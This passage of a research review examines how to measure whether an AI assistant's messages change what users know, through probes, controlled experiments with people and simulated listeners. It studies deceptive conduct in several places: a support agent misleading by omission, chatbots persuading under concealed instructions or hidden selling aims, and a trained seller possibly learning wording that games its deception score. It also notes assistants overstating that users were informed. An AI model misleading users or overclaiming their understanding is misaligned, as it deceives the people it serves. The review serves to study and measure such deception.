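They also found that probes trained on explicit statements about the user can fail in natural conversation. On a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1, such probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 on similar statements but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the compressed numbers from natural conversations scored 0.67. A probe trained on sentences like "I know the backup failed" might therefore miss knowledge that Ana's messages only imply.

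The 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues studied do not include what the user knows. In principle, researchers could add the question "Does this user know that the report is lost?" and take readings before and after the assistant's message.

A change between the readings would not necessarily mean that Ana's knowledge had changed. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction in the activations that initially separates true answers from false ones. During some conversations, the separation reversed for questions about the topic under discussion but stayed fairly stable for general questions. A probe for Ana's knowledge could go wrong in the same way. To catch this, a checker would need to test the probe on facts from the same conversation that she clearly did or didn't know throughout.

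### From the model's picture to Ana

Even a perfect readout of the model's picture of Ana would measure only that picture, which could be wrong about her. In Chen and colleagues' study, the probe classified one man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. The probe had his gender wrong, but its reading matched how the model was treating him. Holmov and colleagues deliberately try to recover the model's picture of the user, whether or not that picture is accurate.

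Better probes can't remove this limit, because a model's activations depend only on the model and its input. Suppose two users have identical conversations with the assistant, but only one of them read the email about the backup. If nothing in the assistant's input reflects this difference, the activations are the same and every probe gives the same reading for both users. A reading of "she knows" would then be wrong about the user who didn't read the email.

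Researchers could still measure how often the model's representation of what a user knows matches what the user actually knows. They would have people work with an assistant, record the probe's reading after each message, and then test what each person knows. Some participants should know that the backup was the only copy, while others believe there is a second. Some should receive the message when they are too busy to read it carefully. The probe would be useful only if it predicted their answers better than the wording of the message and any read receipts did.

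None of the studies above made this comparison. Chen and colleagues came closest by comparing their probe's readings with what 19 participants had reported about themselves. After six turns of conversation, the readings of age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, they were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Those attributes stay the same during a conversation, whereas Ana's knowledge may change with a single message, or fail to change when the assistant expects it to.

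## Experiments that test what people know afterwards

Logs and activations don't show whether Ana understood a message, so researchers have to test people. One test afterwards isn't enough, because someone who answers correctly may have known the answer already or heard it from somebody else.

### Isolating the effect of a message

Suppose a company stages an exercise to find out whether the email "The backup failed" makes employees realise that a shared report is lost. The report disappears, and chance decides which 200 of the 400 employees receive the email. All 400 answer questions about the report just before the email goes out, an hour after it and a week after it. In this invented example, the share who know that the report is lost changes as follows:

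| Group | Before the email | An hour later | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the email | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Receives nothing | 20% | 45% | 50% |

In the first hour, the share rises by 50 points among people who receive the email. It also rises by 25 points among the others, because some of them open the folder and find it empty. The effect of the email is the difference between the two rises:

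(70 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 25 percentage points.

A week later, the same calculation gives 10 points.

The test before the email identifies people who already knew. The people who receive nothing are the *control group*, and their results show what would have happened without the email. People selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average next time, because the first score was partly luck. Without a control group, this *regression to the mean* can look like an effect of the email.

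Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the email. If the company compared people who opened the email with people who didn't, those who opened it might also be the ones who check their folders. The comparison therefore has to include everyone in the email group, even those who never opened it. The delayed test shows whether people still know the information when they need it. In the example, most of the email's advantage disappears within a week, partly because some readers forget and partly because other people find out.

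The first test must not reveal the news, so the company might ask, "Where could you find a copy of the report today?" The company could also skip the first test. With enough people, random assignment makes prior knowledge about equal in the two groups, so comparing their later answers still gives the average effect, though it won't show which people learned something.

Researchers also have to choose what to measure. A *knowledge test* contains questions whose answers they can mark right or wrong, such as "Does any copy of the report still exist?" A *belief rating* records how sure someone is of a statement, often from 0 to 100. *Self-reported learning* is the person's answer to a question like "Did the message tell you anything new?"

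Knowledge tests, belief ratings and ratings of how informative a message is all measure something slightly different from what the assistant claims when it writes "she knows". Ana might pass a knowledge test by guessing, give a high belief rating to something false, or find a message informative without being able to answer any questions about it.

### What a missing baseline costs

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc., all of whom could use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. They worked in pairs on a first task and individually on a second. In the treatment group, each pair had to meet online, talk through a plan and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Before the second task, these participants received training that presented AI as a "thought partner". Control pairs did the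 first task however they liked, then received ordinary training in Copilot's features.

The researchers asked participants about their beliefs, such as those about experimenting with AI, after the first task and after the second. Between these measurements, the treatment group's average on the five-point scale for experimentation rose by 0.26 while the control group's fell by 0.02, so the training appears to have worked.

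But by the time of the first measurement, the treatment group's beliefs were already less favourable than the control group's, by about a third of a standard deviation. Many of the treatment group's pairs had struggled with the required procedure, and some never connected. If both groups had started the day at 4.0 and the frustrating task had lowered the treatment group to 3.7, a rise to 3.96 would be a recovery. If the treatment group had started the day at 3.7, the same rise would be a gain. We can't tell which happened without a measurement from the start of the day.

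Farach and colleagues consider recovery the more likely explanation. When they adjusted for the beliefs people held after the first task, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant on any scale. That adjustment doesn't fully replace a baseline, because the first task had already affected the scores it uses.

The control group also worked in the morning and the treatment group in the afternoon, so the time of day could explain part of any difference. A baseline wouldn't have removed that problem. To isolate the effect of the training, the researchers would also have needed people who followed the difficult procedure and then received ordinary training.

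### Correct suggestions that people didn't adopt

The most relevant experiment so far for an assistant that informs people is about medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being ill in written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they considered relevant.

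Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on the second group's list.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Participants didn't give an answer before looking for help, so the experiment can show whether access to a model led to better answers on average, but not who changed their mind.

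Given the full scenario and working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used a model did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

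The transcripts show where the information went missing.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model named a relevant condition when it had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

About a quarter of the correct answers never came up in conversation, and many of those that did were missing from participants' answers. Bean and colleagues don't give the overlap between the last two rows, but subtracting one from the other gives a minimum for how often this happened. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of its users named one. So in at least 31% of all conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition but the participant's answer didn't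 include one. For Command R+, the minimum is 38%. For each model, this happened in at least 47% of the conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition.

Suppose an assistant reported after each of these conversations, "I told the user that it could be meningitis, so they know." Where meningitis was a relevant condition, the log would show that the assistant had mentioned it, but "so they know" would be unsupported in about half the cases.

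Participants may have had good reason to hesitate. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better at choosing than someone who picked from the model's suggestions at random. A correct suggestion is much less useful when the model also gives two incorrect ones and doesn't indicate which is correct.

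Researchers can't tell from the final answers why a participant left out a correct suggestion. The participant may have skimmed past it, forgotten it, or considered and rejected it. To distinguish these cases, researchers could ask participants, "Which conditions did the assistant mention?" and "Which of them do you think you might have?"

### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Someone with the gallstones scenario, for example, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

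Small differences in what people wrote could greatly change the advice they got. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would probably have asked about.

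The models made other mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Two others focused on a minor term in the participant's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. Two said their choices depended partly on how human the model seemed, and one of them noted that it had sounded confident. Another participant apparently held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

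After the experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. They had been worse at naming relevant conditions and no better at choosing the level of care.

The experiment has limits. Participants were role-playing, without the pain or fear that might make a sick person read more or less carefully. The medical conditions were common, so people in the control group could often rely on what they already knew.

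The models are also old. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and unlike many current models, none of the three reasoned at length before answering. Newer models may ask better questions and give fewer wrong suggestions, which would reduce both losses in the table. But the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in almost 95% of cases when they had all the facts, so medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but leave open whether the people using them will also do better. Only new experiments with people can settle that, and the 2024 percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for current assistants.

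### Easier to use, but no better on the test

When an assistant explains something well, users may think they have learned it. *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) compared what people learned from three systems with how they rated those systems. The 124 participants had studied biology and were learning about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

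All three systems drew on the same textbook. One was a chatbot that answered with text and pictures from the book, another was the same chatbot without pictures, and the third was a search tool that highlighted relevant passages. Participants took a ten-question test on cell division, watched a 15-minute video about meiosis, used their system for 15 to 25 minutes and took another ten-question test.

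| System | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with text and pictures | 6.92 | 7.24 |
| Chatbot with text only | 6.91 | 6.55 |
| Textbook search | 6.98 | 6.77 |

Participants rated both chatbots as easier to use and more engaging than the search tool, but average scores on the final test were lowest with the text-only chatbot. The difference between it and the search tool was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that people learned less from the chatbot. Still, its better ratings came with no measurable advantage in knowledge. The only significant difference in scores was between the two chatbots.

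The two tests contained different questions, so subtracting one score from the other is meaningless, and the apparent drop for two of the groups in the table doesn't show that they forgot anything. The first test does show that the groups started out equal. To measure a gain, Taneja and colleagues would have needed to use the same questions twice, or two sets proven to be equally difficult. They also had no group that only watched the video, so nobody can tell how much the systems contributed to the final scores.

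Seven of the ten final questions involved pictures, which may have favoured the chatbot that showed them, and a test with fewer pictures might have produced a smaller gap. The picture questions don't make the result wrong, since biologists need to recognise the stages of meiosis.

Taneja and colleagues suggest that a text-only chatbot can create an illusion of learning. That is plausible, but they asked participants whether the system was engaging, clear and helpful, not how much they thought they had learned. A direct test would ask people to predict their scores before seeing the questions. The researchers also tested participants immediately, so the experiment can't show what anyone remembered a week later.

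### Which part of a message changes a belief

Knowledge tests work for meiosis because people seldom have a stake in the answer. Someone who already holds a firm belief has to accept the message as well as understand it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested what makes people revise their beliefs in conspiracy theories after talking to an AI model.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their reasons for believing it. A language model summarised the theory in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). Only those who gave at least 50 went on to talk to a model that argued against the theory. They then rated the same statement again.

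The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and the second had 903.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | The model aims to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | The model writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| 1 | The instructions present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
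| 1 | Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | The model tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| 2 | The model sends one message instead of holding a dialogue | 11.8 |
| 2 | The model and participant discuss something unrelated | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the model relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed several things at once, including facts, sources and logical argument, so the experiment doesn't show which of them people responded to.

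The control group had conversations about subjects such as cats and dogs. Some regression to the mean was likely because everyone's belief had to start at 50 or above. But belief fell by only 1.4 points in this group, so regression can't explain a fall of 14.6 points.

More people dropped out during the standard dialogue (5.1%) than during the single message (0.8%). This could have inflated the result if people left because they disliked being contradicted. When Costello and colleagues assumed that no one who dropped out had changed their belief, the standard dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the control conversation.

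The researchers also checked whether the first rating had distorted the result. Participants normally explained their belief before rating it, and explaining a belief can expose its weak points. When participants rated the belief first, their confidence fell by a similar amount, 10.3 points. It also fell by a similar amount, 13.3 points, when the statement left out the participant's own evidence, so people had become less confident in the theory itself and had not just conceded a detail.

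The single message is the closest of these to an email. It kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, although the true figure could plausibly be as low as 58%. So an assistant may be able to change Ana's mind with one message, without a conversation, if the message addresses her reasons for her belief. Here, the assistant would need to mention that the copy on her laptop is gone.

These averages also show that people can believe something less strongly and still think it is true. In the second experiment, the average rating after the standard dialogue was 65.9, still on the "true" side of the scale. Of the people who began above 50, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the model had reported after every dialogue, "I explained the evidence, so they no longer believe it", it would have been wrong about roughly three in four of these people, even though the dialogue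 had a large effect by the standards of this research.

Participants gave the second rating straight after the conversation. In a 2024 study by the same researchers using the same method, the effect was still there two months later, which makes it less likely that participants were only being polite. The newer versions of the conversation had no follow-up, so it isn't known whether the effect of a single message lasts as long as that of a dialogue.

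### When there is no right answer

A belief rating shows that a message moved people, but not whether it moved them towards the truth. Policy questions may have no agreed truth to compare with. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead used the *deliberative poll* as its standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then give their opinions again.

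The researchers took 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and AI chatbots from four earlier US polls. They had 4,088 people rate some of the proposals, talk to one of six AI models and then rate the same proposals again. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest discussed travel. The travel conversations let the researchers check whether merely using a chatbot changed people's opinions, as it might have, since some of the proposals were about chatbots.

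Average opinions tended to move in the same direction after the conversations as they had in the polls. The researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls, was practically unchanged after the conversations. Two processes can therefore shift the average similarly but affect individuals differently, and a checker that looked only at averages would miss the difference.

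About 44% of participants who had discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Participants rated some models as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, with GPT-5 near the bottom on most measures. Yet Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference between the models in how much they changed people's opinions. As with the text-only chatbot, people's assessment of a conversation was a poor guide to how it had affected them.

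### Telling people what a message is for

In all these experiments, people respond both to the assistant's words and to what they think the assistant is doing. Researchers can test this by describing the same assistant in different ways.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would take and the order to hide its purpose. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt to the notice.

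| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Revealing the purpose and instructions halved the effect. People who saw them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. The card contained several pieces of information, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from learning the purpose and how much from learning of the order to conceal it. An assistant that admits its aim might lose less of its effect.

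In an incidental result, 29.5% of the people who received no notice remembered seeing an AI label, so users' answers about what they saw can be wrong. If Ana says she remembers a message about the backup, she may be reconstructing what the assistant would probably have sent.

Even a general warning can have a similar effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before a political conversation, some participants read that developers can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

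In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this didn't reduce the change significantly more than the general warning did. The warnings also didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI, so they seem to have made people wary of that conversation rather than of AI in general.

The 48.1% figure may understate how much the warning protected people. The model usually argued against the participant's initial view, so regression to the mean would have moved people in the model's direction even if it had persuaded nobody. The warning can't prevent that part of the change, but the calculation includes it in the total. Comparing people who saw the warning with people who didn't is still fair, because regression to the mean should be about the same in both groups.

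Costello and colleagues' result looks different. When they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss, but it makes a loss of half the effect unlikely. Orchinik and Rand suggest this may be because warnings work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. Someone's wish to convince you matters less when they show you that a document is a forgery than when they give you only one side's arguments on housing policy, where both sides have reasonable ones.

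The warnings were also worded differently. Costello and colleagues told participants only that the AI would try to persuade them. The warnings in the political experiments also mentioned selective information or concealment, which gives people a reason to discount the evidence itself. No experiment has yet tested both kinds of warning on both topics, so either the topic or the wording could explain the difference in results.

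A warning can add an event to an event model. Suppose Ana learns that the assistant has instructions to send "the backup failed" whether or not it did, to make people save extra copies. She now has to consider an event in which the assistant sends this message although the backup worked, so she can no longer learn from the message that the backup failed, even though the words and the log entry are the same as before.

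An assistant that wants Ana to act might write, "I'm telling you this so that you start rewriting the report today." The assistant is being honest about its purpose, but this could make her more cautious about the news itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that merely stating who is speaking has this effect, but an everyday request from an assistant is also very different from a campaign with secret instructions. A company that tests the message "The backup failed" on its employees should include whatever the assistant will say about its reasons, because people may respond differently to the same news without it.

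## Simulated listeners in place of people

An experiment with people takes weeks and tests only some messages, while an assistant may send hundreds a day. A simulated listener, a language model that plays the user or estimates her beliefs, can score all of them at low cost. A checker can question it without revealing the information being tested to Ana, the user. The checker can also reset it before trying a different wording, which isn't possible with Ana because she would remember the first one.

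The method assumes that the simulated listener starts with Ana's beliefs, including her belief about the laptop copy, and that it notices the same things and draws the same conclusions as she would. If another model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation, those estimates must also be right.

### Distance from the truth

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, proposed a score called *belief misalignment*. It measures deception by its effect on the listener instead of by the truth of each sentence. The calculation has five steps:

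1. Split the relevant facts into features, each of which is true (1) or false (0). For a house, these might be whether it is big and whether it has a garage.
2. Have two language models talk, one as the speaker and one as the listener.
3. At the start, and again after each message from the speaker, ask a language model to estimate what the listener believes about each feature.
4. Add up the differences between these estimates and the truth to get the listener's distance from the truth, d.
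5. Subtract the distance at the start from the distance at the end, and divide by the number of messages the speaker sent, n.

Belief misalignment = (d_end − d_start) / n

A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth. The estimates in between cancel out of the total, but they show which message misled the listener.

Suppose the two features are f (the backup failed) and r (the report is lost), and both are true. Ana has seen an automatic alert, so she is already fairly sure of f. The assistant sends two true messages. The numbers here are invented probabilities, whereas the estimates in the published examples are all 0 or 1.

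| Moment | Ana's belief in f | Ana's belief in r | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| After "The backup failed" | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| After "I saved a copy to your laptop last month" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

The score is (0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.2. The assistant saved the copy, but a clean-up program has since deleted it. Checking each sentence against the log would find nothing wrong, yet Ana is now almost certain that the report is safe.

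The total can also hide such a mistake. If Ana had not seen the alert and her initial belief in f had been 0.2, her initial distance would have been 1.2. The same two messages would then score (0.9 − 1.2) / 2 = −0.15, which looks like an improvement, although she ends up with the same false belief about the report. Ten more messages of small talk would shrink the original score from 0.2 to 0.03. The estimate for r is therefore a better check of "she knows the report is lost" than the total.

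In a similar example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. A lie can also improve the buyer's beliefs. If a small house has many bedrooms and the seller says it is big, the buyer may correctly expect many bedrooms. The main experiments leave out such links between features because human raters would have found the conversations hard to judge.

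Those experiments include speakers who mislead by omission or vague wording. In a separate demonstration, a customer asks a shop's support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen. The agent praises its "responsive panel" but never answers the question. The customer ends up with false beliefs about three of five features, although a model used to detect deceptive sentences flags none.

### Agreement with human judges

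The researchers used four tasks. A seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents divide up books, hats and balls. They generated more than 24,000 dialogues, and 20 people rated 60 of them for deceptiveness on a five-point scale. The table shows how closely each automatic measure followed those ratings.

| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with people's ratings |
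|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement away from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Any change in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Messages that a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Messages that a model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A model's rating of each message from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment did best, but with 60 dialogues its lead over deceptive regret could easily be due to chance. Deceptive regret is flawed because it penalises an honest seller for correcting a buyer's mistakes.

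People in this test observed conversations and judged how deceptive each conversation looked. The listeners were language models, so the correlation can't show whether the estimated beliefs match those of a person who received the messages.

Some of the published estimates are hard to believe even for a simulated listener. In one conversation, a patient wants to eat more protein but doesn't want to give up carbohydrates or exercise regularly. At the start, the estimates show the patient holding correct beliefs about all five ways of boosting energy. The nutritionist then replies only about protein, and the estimates change to match exactly what the patient wants to do. The model seems to have recorded the patient's wishes as beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the conversation's positive score to a misleading remark about carbohydrates, but the estimate for carbohydrates had changed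 three replies earlier.

In another example, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen, but the model's final estimate is that the donor doesn't believe the charity is planning one. Similarly, if Ana wrote "I really don't want to write this report again", such a model might estimate that she thinks it is safe.

### Training against the score

Abdulhai and colleagues also used the score as a penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B as the house seller, and its belief misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its reward for the sales task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Honest selling would be expected to lower this reward somewhat if it attracts fewer unsuitable buyers.

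Telling models to be honest did not reliably help. On the house task, it lowered Gemma 2's score from 0.40 to 0.33 but raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 0.68 to 0.75.

These figures measure how the listener's distance from the truth changed, not the share of messages that mislead. Raw scores on the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a listener whose distance from the truth hadn't changed would score about 0.67. A score of 0.49 would then mean that the average buyer had moved towards the truth, and that the training had made the seller more informative rather than stopping it from misleading people.

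Either way, training and testing used the same kind of estimate. The seller may have learned to inform its listener, or it may have learned wording that happens to produce correct estimates from the model. Only a test with human buyers could show which it learned.

### Agents that tell each other what they have seen

Simulated listeners can also reply. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) studied two agents doing household tasks together in a simulated home. The agents start in different rooms, and neither can see what the other has seen, so messages should help them build a shared picture of the home.

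The researchers counted an agent as believing in everything it had seen and everything its partner had mentioned. They measured agreement as the number of things both agents believed in, divided by the number that at least one believed in.

Suppose one agent has seen a cup, a lamp and a book, and the other has seen the lamp, the book and a plate. They share two of the four objects, so the overlap is 0.5. If the first agent mentions the cup, the second adds it to its beliefs, and the overlap rises to 3/4, or 0.75. If the first agent instead mentions a vase that doesn't exist, only the second agent adds the vase, and the overlap falls to 2/5, or 0.4.

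The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column excludes mentions of things neither agent had seen. Some differences are slightly off because of rounding.

| Condition | Overlap in what they had seen | Overlap in beliefs | Difference | Difference without unseen things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Sending a message takes a turn | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
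| Messages are free | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.05 | +0.06 |

Messages therefore reduced agreement overall, but they would have increased it if the agents had mentioned only things that at least one of them had seen. About two thirds of the things they mentioned were ones that no agent had seen. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe these as hallucinated or forecast, so some may have been guesses about rooms the agents had not yet explored.

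The agents almost stopped duplicating each other's actions once they could message each other, but they also completed fewer tasks. The success rate fell from 71% without messages to 53% when sending a message used up a turn and 41% when it didn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large also did worse with messages. When messages didn't use up a turn, the agents often repeated nearly identical status updates and became even more likely to mention things their partner had already seen.

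All three models are old, so the rate of invented objects may not apply to current ones. One weakness of the measure would remain even with newer models, because the score rises when the agents agree, whether or not their shared belief is true. In the example above, if the second agent replies "I'll fetch the vase", the first agent adds the vase too and the overlap rises to 3/5, or 0.6, higher than before anyone spoke.

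The measure also assumes, without testing, that users believe whatever the assistant mentions. As soon as the message arrived, it would count Ana as believing that the backup had failed. It can still show that an assistant is telling people about things that don't exist.

### Predicting how far people move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with changes in real people's beliefs. In the study, 1,035 adults in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as selling something. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

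Four models then received each transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating.

| Model | Correlation between predicted and actual change | Average size of error | Average of predicted minus actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

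The correlations show that the transcripts contain information about who will change their mind. But people's ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would give an average error of 15.7 points. Only GPT-4o had a clearly lower error, and two models had higher ones.

Shen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o predicts too little change and that Gemini and Llama predict too much. These biases are small compared with the errors for individuals. DeepSeek's errors averaged out to almost zero, but its prediction for any one person was typically off by 15.6 points.

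Adding age, education, personality scores and other details about the person improved DeepSeek's correlation only from 0.38 to 0.42 and left the other models' almost unchanged. Giving a simulated listener Ana's job title and personality therefore probably won't make it much more like her. Her beliefs about the laptop copy probably matter more.

GPT-4o predicted best (a correlation of 0.54) when the adviser used the person's profile and had a harmful hidden aim. When the adviser used the profile but had a helpful hidden aim, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. Perhaps obvious pressure is easier to recognize in a transcript than gentle influence.

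The researchers also tested nine existing scores for manipulation, deception and persuasion, using GPT-4o as the judge. Eight were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved, and the best, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated at only 0.14. This is another reason not to treat agreement with observers, such as the 0.788 for belief misalignment, as evidence about listeners.

Most of the statements in this study were matters of opinion, such as whether AI can provide emotional support. Predicting whether someone has learned a plain fact may be easier.

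### Simulated patients who do too well

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment, which did have right answers, with language models in place of the participants. Each simulated patient got help from one of the same three models. They ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

| Result | Simulated patients | Real participants using the same models |
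|---|---|---|
| Chose the right level of care | 57.3% | under 44.2% |
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |

The simulation gave overly optimistic results on both measures. A likely reason is that a simulated patient passes on the details of its scenario more fully and doesn't overlook a suggestion in the reply. In the conversations with people, information went missing at both of these points.

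The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Running ten was therefore often little better than running one, and the results did not show how much real people differ.

A simulation that always overestimates how well people do could still be useful if it identified the difficult scenarios. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line through the average scores for each scenario. With GPT-4o, for every 10 points better that simulated patients did on the level of care in a scenario, people did about 3.3 points better, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 5.8. With Llama 3 and Command R+, people did 3.1 and 2.0 points better, and both ranges reached zero.

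For naming medical conditions, the lines were flat or sloped slightly downwards, so the simulated scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Each line is based on only ten scenarios, so there may be a moderate relationship that the experiment missed. Still, using the simulation to decide where to improve the medical models would have been close to choosing at random.

### What did she believe before the message?

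To tell whether the assistant informed Ana, a checker needs to know what she believed beforehand. A convenient method would be to give a model the whole conversation and ask what she believed before and after. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests this with DToM-Track, a set of 5,794 multiple-choice questions about dialogues in which someone changes their mind.

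In one dialogue, Alex assumes he can book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns he has to book 24 hours ahead. The questions cover what he believed before the change, what he believes after it, and when he changed his mind. Each question has four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Question | Average of six models |
|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% |
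| What does the person believe now? | 63.9% |
| What did the person believe before? | 27.7% |

The models usually noticed that a belief had changed but were barely better than chance at recalling the old one. The best, Llama 3.3-70B, reached 40.9%. Llama 3.1-8B scored 12.1%, well below chance, so it must have favored a wrong option, most likely the new belief. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with recency effects in human memory, where new information interferes with old.

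If a simulated listener makes the same mistake about Ana, it will read "The backup failed", correctly infer that she now knows this, and then report that she knew all along. The message will seem to have had no effect. Similarly, if the assistant has misled her into believing that the report is safe, the simulated listener may assume she already believed this and miss that the assistant misled her.

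The six models are small or fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Language models also wrote the dialogues and checked the questions, and no people took the test, so some answers marked as correct may be wrong. Still, a checker can easily avoid the risk by having a model estimate Ana's beliefs from only the conversation so far, before the assistant sends the message, and saving the result. Belief misalignment already uses an estimate from the start of the conversation.

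### Calibration against people

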